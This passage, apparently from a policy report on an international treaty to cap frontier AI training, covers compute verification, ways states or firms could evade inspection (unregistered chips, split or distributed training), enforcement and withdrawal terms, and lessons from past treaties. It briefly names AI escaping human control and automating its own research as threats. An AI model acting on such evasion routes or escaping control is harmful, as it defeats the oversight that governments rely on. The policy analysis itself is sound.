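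Locating chips is one of the easier problems. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay shows the maximum distance between the chip and the server. According to a study that Ansari cites, a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Recognising AI training is harder. In one set of tests, software that analysed signals such as power use and network traffic identified it with 95 percent accuracy, but the operators were not trying to disguise it. Even at that accuracy, if 5 of 1,000 computing jobs were secret training and the software misjudged 5 percent of each type, it would flag about 5 real cases and 50 false alarms. Inspectors would need another way to tell them apart.

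A training record could help inspectors check the runs that developers declare. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, list the data used between them, and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy so that any later change could be detected. Inspectors would choose a stretch of training, repeat it on a computer that both sides trusted, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Nobody has yet developed a version of this method that is both provably secure and efficient enough to use. The method also could not reveal undeclared runs.

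Counters inside the chips would provide more direct evidence. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed its counters to find faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would be in general use between 2032 and 2035. Scher and colleagues hope that adding such controls to existing chips would take only a year or two once the technology was ready.

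Until then, their treaty would rely on inspectors stationed permanently at data centres, helped by cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. This rule makes up for some of the missing technology, but it would be expensive for a company whose chips were doing harmless work if the company could not prove it.

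Ansari argues that chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. IAEA seals work on the same principle. A government with a specialised laboratory might defeat the controls on a few chips, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. A government could do more damage by adding a hidden weakness at the factory. China would have good reason to worry about this if it had to depend on controls in American-designed chips.

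### Interviews, informants and satellites

A small team could work on a more efficient training method using ordinary computers, which no chip register would cover. Scher and colleagues therefore propose monitoring people as well as chips. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. A national agency would keep in contact with experts in related fields. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, check where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

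The researcher's home government could oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. But a Chinese engineer is unlikely to describe a secret laboratory to an American inspector while a Chinese official listens, and an American engineer with a security clearance would be just as careful. Informants might be more useful. The draft cancels any secrecy agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation and promises them and their families asylum.

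Each country would also use its own intelligence services. As in Cold War arms treaties, the parties would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or hide activities from them. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think those below 100 could be quite hard to find.

The layers help most if they do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose chip inventories, site inspections, hardware records, interviews and national intelligence each have a 20 percent chance of exposing a violation. If they work independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). That is above the 40 percent needed in the first section's basic example but just below the 70 percent needed when secret cheating is more valuable.

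But a government might build a secret site with chips that had never entered the register. Inspectors would not know to visit the site and would receive no hardware records from it. They would have only interviews and intelligence to rely on, and the chance of detection would fall to 36 percent. Better chip technology would do little to raise that chance, so governments would still need spies and informants even if the research Ansari calls for succeeded.

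### What happens after a breach

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a government accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The WTO, by comparison, allows 60 days for consultations. A 10,000-chip cluster would still exceed the draft's computing cap before the explanation was due, although building a superintelligence would presumably take far more computing than the cap allows.

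If the explanation is unconvincing, the complaining state can ask the council for a challenge inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council acts only by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state no such veto.

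The If Anyone Builds It draft would fix this. Eight of its council's 15 members could order an inspection, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no vetoes. The accused state would still have a say in choosing the inspectors. The draft would hold the superpowers to account much better, which is a reason to doubt that they would ratify it.

Both drafts also allow individual states to take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A state could use them against any country, inside or outside the treaty, if it had credible evidence of work towards superintelligence. It would normally have to try sanctions first, and would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended. The council would review the action only after it had begun. A government could therefore attack based on its own judgement,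 which Grant and Keohane would call self-help.

Such attacks would also be legally doubtful. States outside the treaty would not have agreed to them, and lawyers dispute whether the right of self-defence in the UN Charter covers an attack meant to prevent a future danger.

Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. But the bombing is weak support for combining inspection with force, because inspectors then lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. They could also lose track of chips that survived an attack. The threat of bombing might restrain a small country, but the United States and China could hardly use it against each other without risking nuclear war. If one broke the treaty, the other's main response would again be to stop limiting its own AI development.

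The Conditional AI Safety Treaty's recommendations contain no penalty for a government that ignores an order to pause a model. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives for joining, but they do not include a trade penalty in their treaty. Without one, the other members would have to rely on the Vienna Convention's default remedy and suspend their own obligations.

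### Why a fixed cap becomes weaker

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that more efficient training methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a little over four years after the treaty began, a run of 10²² FLOP, small enough to need no approval, would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If a regulator lowered the cap on a fixed schedule, the next such invention could leave the cap too high.

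For this reason, both drafts restrict research. The If Anyone Builds It draft restricts any research that improves the efficiency of frontier AI and all research into forms of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues restrict only research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification, and they exempt specific uses such as medical diagnosis. Their narrower rule would interfere less with ordinary science but be harder to apply, since a better way to train a medical model might also improve a general one.

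Developers can also improve a model after its main training. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model, typically uses less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to research that Ansari reviews. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be less than 10²³ FLOP, within the draft's separate cap for existing models. Giving a model more computing time for each question can also make it more capable without adding to its training compute. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers.

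Training no longer has to happen in one place. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier training. A developer might also divide a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them provides enough computing to have to report it. The companies would be more likely to notice if they shared information with one another or with a regulator.

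A treaty concluded now would also have to deal with what existing models can do. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. They warned that once models could automate much of AI research, inspectors would need to monitor how people used them as well as how companies trained them. As Amodei notes, AI has since begun to speed up its own development. A company might therefore comply with the training cap while using permitted models to do forbidden research. Checking for this would be much more intrusive than checking training. Ansari found no comprehensive plan for governing the computing used to run models.

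### Relaxing the limits and leaving the treaty

Scher and colleagues would keep their limits until researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. They also suggest requiring strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored AI project. Finke looks at how governments could agree that such conditions had been met, assuming a similar compute cap and a treaty between China and NATO members.

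None of the simpler tests for when to lift the limits is satisfactory. A fixed end date is easy to verify but unrelated to the danger, and companies could use the last months to prepare for a race. If the test were a period without AI incidents, somebody who wanted the limits to continue could cause an incident. A panel of experts might judge the risk more accurately, but governments would be reluctant to give it such an important decision.

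Technical tests can mislead as well. Finke describes a test of a system designed to resist misuse. In about 3,000 hours, no tester obtained harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded within five days.

Finke therefore recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would then have to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. The ozone regime also settled its details in a second step, but the limits in Finke's proposal would apply from the first day.

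A government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the treaty to lapse. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of parties might be enough. The five-year term is also a problem if the efficiency trend continues. Unless the treaty restricted research, a training run at the cap would then achieve as much after five years as one 243 times larger did at the start. The new organisation might have to recommend lowering the cap before it could consider raising it.

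Finke would let a state withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The clause is meant for cases where a country outside the treaty suddenly obtains enough chips to match the leading members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with a much longer notice period, a member might still be bound by the cap when the outsider's data centre opened. That notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

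Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice of withdrawal because they worry more about what the departing state will do. That state would have to give up its monitored chips and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable, and other states could still attack it if it worked towards superintelligence. These terms would deter withdrawal if other states could enforce them, but they probably could not do so against the United States or China. Either country might also refuse to join a treaty that it could leave only by giving up its AI industry.

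A four-month notice period may therefore be more realistic, but it would not reassure the remaining members much. Once the period expired, the departing state could exceed the old cap within days using the chips it already had, so the others would need to prepare their response during those four months.

### The advocates' case and the costs

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, and the researcher Akash Wasil argue that developers should have to show that their systems are safe before building them. Scholefield and colleagues note that this is normal in other high-risk industries. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. Miotti and Wasil accept that nobody can yet fully prove that an AI system is safe, so in practice regulators would have to rely on broader risk assessments.

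Scher and colleagues compare such standards with the roughly 10 percent chance of human extinction that many experts attach to future AI. The comparison is imperfect because the AI figure summarises people's opinions, while engineers can estimate the chance of reactor failure partly from experience with the equipment. But a government could doubt the exact number and still think the risk is far higher than it accepts elsewhere.

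Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They also warn against waiting for clearer evidence, because by then there would be more chips to find and perhaps more secret data centres. This growing difficulty is the best argument for starting a chip inventory early, even for governments undecided about a ban.

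Inspections could expose developers' secrets, because Scher and colleagues' draft would require developers to show foreign inspectors the training code and data for medium-sized training runs. The inspectors would work under supervision and could not take data away, and checks at military sites could rely less on physical access and more on automation. These precautions would protect files better than ideas, because inspectors would remember the methods they saw. Hardware that could confirm compliance without revealing those methods would be better, but it still needs research.

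The treaty would also concentrate power. Governments would track researchers and control the chips, and an authoritarian government could use both to suppress its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would be worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That is persuasive if superintelligence is likely soon and its makers can control it. It is less persuasive to countries outside the council, which would have to obey limits that the United States and China could change without their consent. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist controls that give so much power to the few states that produce chips. Giving the importing countries votes, as the If Anyone Builds It draft does, would answer this objection better than promising to treat them fairly.

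The cap would also deprive people of some benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running and could exempt areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, which would preserve many current uses but not the discoveries that might come from larger general models. They acknowledge this loss, along with the loss of America's lead and damage to industry and financial markets, but consider the danger of continuing AI development greater. A reader who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could reasonably disagree.

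Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for a ban, so they also sketch a gradual path. The United States and China would start with joint declarations and limited sharing of information, then set up secure channels between officials. The incident channel announced in September 2026 is one such step. Next, each would give the other advance notice of major training runs and a confidential annual account of its most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of the data centres. Neither government has announced such an exchange. It would not require either country to slow down, but if the two later agreed on a cap, inspectors would have a first set of figures to check.

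## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main regimes by the four parts of accountability, the bodies that enforce them at home, and their results so far.

| Regime | Standard | Information | Judgement | Consequence | Who enforces at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Binding emission limits for rich states | Inventories, foreign reviewers | Enforcement branch | Smaller next allowance; no emissions trading | Governments; in the EU, a trading law | Full participants complied, many easily; the US never joined and Canada left |
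| Paris Agreement | Targets each state sets itself | Reports, expert review | Only on missing targets or reports | Reputation | Governments, sometimes courts | Wide membership, weak pledges; the US left |
| Montreal Protocol | Common phase-out dates | Trade data, air samples | Meeting of the parties | Aid or loss of trade | Licensing and customs officials | CFC use almost ended, despite illegal production in China |
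| Nuclear safeguards | No diversion to weapons | National accounts, inspections | IAEA board | UN sanctions, subject to veto | Nuclear authorities | Few new nuclear states, but North Korea is one |
| New START | Equal limits on warheads | Data exchange, mutual inspection | None independent | The other side stops complying | Armed forces | Nine years of inspections; expired in 2026 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Complete ban | Declarations, inspections | OPCW members | Lost voting rights; trade limits on outsiders | National authorities, criminal courts | All declared stocks destroyed; Syria cheated |
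| WTO | Trade rules | Complaints, policy reviews | Panels, with no working appeal court | Authorised retaliation | Legislatures, trade ministries | Changed some US policy; losers can now block rulings |
| FATF | 40 non-binding recommendations | Evaluations by foreign experts | FATF members | Public listing, less investment | Supervisors, prosecutors | Better laws, patchy enforcement |
| ICAO and the FAA | Minimum safety standards | Audits | ICAO, and the FAA for US routes | Limits on flights | Aviation authorities | Some regulators reformed; many lack staff |
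| AI Framework Convention | Broad human rights duties | National reports | Non-binding recommendations | None | Regulators, courts | Not yet in force |
| National AI laws | Different in each country | Reports to the country's own officials | Regulators, courts | Fines, withdrawal of models | The same bodies | Some protection for residents, little news for foreign governments |
| US–China AI channel | None published | Warnings of incidents | None | None | Unclear | Still being set up in November 2026 |

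Almost every regime in the table collects information, and the best of it came from people outside the suspect government's control, such as foreign inspectors and scientists sampling the air. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that treaty regimes organise this work in very different ways, and that scholars have done little to specify how. The US–China channel relies entirely on what each government chooses to report about itself.

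Judgements and penalties have mostly worked on countries of modest power. Greece repaired its emissions inventory and Mexico fixed its aviation regulator to regain what they had lost. The United States also backed down over steel tariffs, and China closed illegal CFC-11 plants without facing a penalty. But no great power in these cases accepted a serious penalty over something it considered vital to its security.

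Loss of trade or investment has been a stronger incentive to comply than penalties that depend on the offender's cooperation, such as Kyoto's deduction from a future emissions allowance. It also hurts private companies, which then press their governments to comply. National officials do most of the daily enforcement in every regime, and their weaknesses account for much of the gap between good laws and poor results. They do not enforce the rules when their own government is the offender, as in North Korea and Syria.

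Some of the worst failures had little to do with how the agreements worked. The Covid-19 pandemic stopped inspections under New START, the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming, and the United States twice withdrew from the Paris Agreement because of election results.

### Do treaties usually work?

A dozen well-known regimes are too few to show whether treaties usually achieve their aims. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, makes a much larger comparison. Two members of the research team, Poirier and Hoffman, summarise it for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team collected 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, or trade and finance. Poirier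 explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties.

Because the studies measured different things, the team converted their results into Z-statistics. A Z-statistic normally divides an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. A treaty that cut tariffs by 10 percent with a standard error of 4 would have a Z of 2.5, while one that cut infant deaths by 1 percent with a standard error of 0.2 would have a Z of 5. The second result is more certain, but the Z-statistics do not show which treaty did more good.

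Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields the team found no significant effect in the intended direction, and some treaties appeared to do harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour.

The team also compared treaties outside trade and finance with and without mechanisms for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were associated with better results. But trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had them. One likely reason is that if a government breaks a trade deal, it can expect its partners to raise tariffs in response, even without a court's permission. That would also help explain why most world trade still follows WTO terms years after the WTO's appeal court stopped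 working.

Treaties negotiated in smaller groups did better, especially those with fewer than about five countries. Effects were also larger when researchers measured them at signature than after ratification. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves may change governments' behaviour. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already decided to change.

These findings deserve some caution. The study's plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), covered outcomes related to health and the social conditions that affect it, a category broad enough to include armed conflict, trade and carbon emissions. These outcomes do not show directly whether an inspectorate can find a secret weapons plant. Hoffman and colleagues also expected to find no randomised trials, since nobody can assign countries to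 treaties at random.

Countries that join a treaty may differ from those that stay out in ways that also affect the results. Every UN member except the United States has joined the children's convention, so researchers have almost no outsiders to compare them with. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and then face few consequences for ignoring them. Monitoring may also have improved after countries joined, uncovering abuses that had gone unrecorded.

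Political scientists have long debated this problem. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can both attract states that would have behaved well anyway and restrain states once they join, so evidence of the first effect does not rule out the second. The same problem affects the finding on enforcement, since governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

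### Are offenders unable or unwilling to comply?

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states often break treaties because they cannot meet their duties, and so need help more than punishment. They attribute most breaches to unclear treaty language, a lack of money or skill, or economic and social changes that a government did not foresee. They consider sanctions expensive, difficult to organise and of doubtful value, so they want regimes to rely on technical aid, better ways of settling disputes and more transparency. They expect only enough compliance to protect the treaty's purpose, not perfect compliance.

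Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove that states generally keep their promises, but they adopt this as a working assumption for three main reasons. Officials save time by following an existing rule instead of recalculating the national interest each time. The norms that a treaty creates add some pressure to comply. And governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, so they have little reason to break them.

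Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, draw the opposite lesson from that last point. If governments choose treaties they can easily keep, high compliance reveals little about whether they would keep a demanding one. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school district that has cut orchestra rehearsals. Its orchestras make about as few mistakes at concerts as those in a rival district that has made no cuts, but perhaps only because they have switched to easier music.

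"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" measures the depth of a treaty by how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. In the paper's model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 percent and punish cheating by suspending cooperation for a time. The threat of two periods without cooperation can sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of ending cooperation forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

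The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, and Downs and colleagues concede that depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty. As in the first section's model, the penalty must at least offset the gain from cheating.

The two sides also disagree about transparency. Chayes and Chayes think that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because discovery reduces the benefit. In the first section's model, discovery without consequences does not deter cheating. Chayes and Chayes are right when the benefit of cheating depends on secrecy. A government that hoped to build a decisive lead in AI unnoticed would lose much of its advantage if its rival found out early enough to respond. By contrast, a government that exceeds its emissions target gains just as much even if other countries know.

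Both explanations have good support among the cases. Some examples favour Chayes and Chayes. ICAO's audits give some of their lowest scores for qualified staff, Security Council Resolution 1540 never defined the "appropriate effective" laws it requires, and money helped Russia close its CFC factories. Other examples favour the other explanation. Canada understood its Kyoto target and could have afforded to meet it, North Korea and Syria deliberately deceived inspectors, and the United States did not deny that its clean energy bonuses broke WTO rules. Kyoto also illustrates the orchestra problem, since Russia and Ukraine complied with limits far above their actual emissions.

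China's CFC-11 breach fits both accounts. Foam makers cheated to save money, and the central government either could not or did not supervise them closely enough. The Montreal Protocol required its members to change their behaviour a lot but set fairly mild penalties, which seems to count against Downs and colleagues. They could answer that cheap substitutes soon left little temptation to cheat.

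For AI, the way to improve compliance depends largely on what a treaty requires. Clear definitions and help for weak regulators might solve most compliance problems if governments only had to report incidents. A limit on frontier training would be a deep commitment for the United States and China, and neither country lacks the engineers or lawyers to carry it out. If one of them broke the limit, it would probably do so to get ahead of the other, and technical assistance would not change that.

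Full compliance would not prove that the limit was low enough, either. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population collapsed.

### How well the lessons fit AI

People who write about AI treaties draw most on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics object that AI is software, changes faster than nuclear technology did, belongs mainly to private companies and has not caused anything like the shared alarm that followed Hiroshima.

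Hatz accepts these differences but argues that a loose comparison can still be useful. Nuclear history provides ways of thinking about deterrence, makes bold proposals easier to discuss and shows which mistakes to avoid. One such mistake was the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could raise the same objection to an AI treaty that froze development while the United States was ahead.

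Six differences between the cases help to show how well their lessons fit AI.

**How visible the activity is.** Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing. Hatz's review includes work by Sastry and colleagues on the limits of comparing chips with uranium. Unlike uranium, chips emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them. If someone leaks a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, others can copy and use the model without repeating the training. Inspectors cannot recover those copies as police might recover a stolen container of uranium.

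AI compares well with the other cases in how few actors matter, since a few companies make the chips and two countries have most of the leading developers. Poirier and Hoffman's finding about small groups of negotiators gives some support to starting with those two countries. The advantage will probably shrink as training becomes cheaper and China makes more of its own chips.

**How fast the technology changes.** Hatz suspects the most relevant comparison for AI may change faster than researchers can study it. Treaties usually move even more slowly than research. Kyoto's second set of targets, for example, became binding on the day they expired. The best model is the Montreal Protocol's power to tighten existing rules by vote, but the United States and China would be reluctant to let a majority of other countries lower a limit on their AI industries.

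The chemical and aviation regimes show that governments can apply a treaty to private industry, but AI companies have much greater resources than their regulators. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it announced its AI safety institute in 2023. American chemical companies also lobbied for their treaty because they would have lost sales outside it, and no AI developer yet has a similar reason to support one.

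**Whether members can deny outsiders something they need.** Members of an AI treaty could deny advanced chips to outsiders, a penalty that climate negotiators lack. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led by researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Cambridge. The report disputes the value of such a penalty, arguing that technology controls have not stopped AI from spreading, may weaken the countries that impose them and make cooperation harder. AI in general has spread despite the controls, but Moonshot's reported fear of losing access to chips suggests that they can still slow frontier developers. The claim about cooperation is more persuasive, because China has little reason to trust a penalty that the United States already imposes for other purposes.

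The precedents are least encouraging on whether the strongest states will accept judgement. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and saw a common interest in stopping nuclear weapons from spreading. The United States and China might similarly find it easier to agree to restrain other countries than to restrain themselves. The World Internet Conference draws on regimes in other fields and recommends a system centred on the UN. That would give smaller countries a voice, but the United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions, and Poirier and Hoffman found no measurable effects from treaties negotiated through UN agencies.

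AI therefore shares some practical advantages with the ozone problem, since suppliers are concentrated and members can withhold the product. Politically, it is closer to arms control between rivals, and a good register of chips would not change that.

### Waiting for a crisis

In a paper published by Chatham House, a London think tank, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that governments may make rapid progress on AI only after a disaster. They say that weak international institutions, powerful companies and competition between the United States and China currently block binding agreements. A frozen banking system, a deadly mistake by autonomous weapons or an AI system beyond human control could make inaction worse for governments than cooperation. Leaders could then briefly overcome objections that would normally stop them.

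The paper's precedents include the Chernobyl explosion, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which attackers used malicious software to lock computers around the world and demand payment. Governments responded with new nuclear safety agreements, stricter rules for banks and stronger national cybersecurity agencies. Wilkinson and colleagues also discuss Covid-19, where the response was much less coordinated. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began.

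These examples show that a crisis can speed up agreement, but not that agreement requires one. The WTO came out of years of ordinary bargaining. Alarm over the Antarctic ozone hole helped the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, but they finished before scientists had firmly linked the hole to CFCs and before it had caused any visible disaster. The US–China dialogue, though weak, also began without the kind of catastrophe that Wilkinson and colleagues describe.

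Crises have also led to new rules and information more readily than to penalties that great powers accept. The convention on reporting nuclear accidents contains no penalties, and the banking standards adopted after 2008 depend on each country's own law. The AI incidents of 2026 have so far led mainly to national measures, such as Australia's planned regulator.

A rise in the number of incidents does not seem to be enough by itself to produce a treaty. The World Internet Conference cites data in which recorded AI risk incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but no treaty limiting frontier AI followed. Some of that increase probably reflects wider use of AI and more attention to it.

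Relying on a disaster would be especially risky with AI. If people permanently lost control of a powerful system, they would have no chance to apply the lesson. A smaller accident could also make the rivalry worse if one country mistook it for an attack. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises often produce bad rules, and they recommend preparing for one rather than waiting passively. Preparing would be sensible even if their view of the deadlock is too pessimistic.

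The Option Space, a newsletter that has compared past disasters, also concludes that cooperation depends on conditions already in place when the crisis begins. The history of nuclear safeguards supports this. When investigators uncovered Iraq's weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA already had inspectors, legal agreements and a board, so governments could strengthen an existing system.

For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments:

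- draft treaties in advance, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks
- give national AI safety institutes the money and legal authority to act in an emergency, under conditions that legislatures have set beforehand
- develop ways to shut down or repair dangerous models quickly
- build private diplomatic channels and networks of technical experts
- arrange for companies to share information about failures.

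Countries can begin most of this work on their own. A country can decide who may order a model offline, and practise doing it, without permission from China or America. Existing bodies can also take on some of the work. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

Chatham House proposes drafting ready-made treaties now and leaving enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments are ready to approve them. That would make drafting easier, but it would postpone the parts of accountability that have been hardest to achieve under existing regimes. In a crisis, leaders might then have an agreed list of forbidden conduct but only days to decide who judges a breach and what happens after one. The drafters could at least prepare several versions of the missing clauses,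 including temporary measures that would expire unless governments renewed them.

Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, offers an early chance to start. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain could use the presidency to lead on safeguards against losing control of AI, but would need the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, so Britain could ask them to agree on which incidents require a warning and who must respond.
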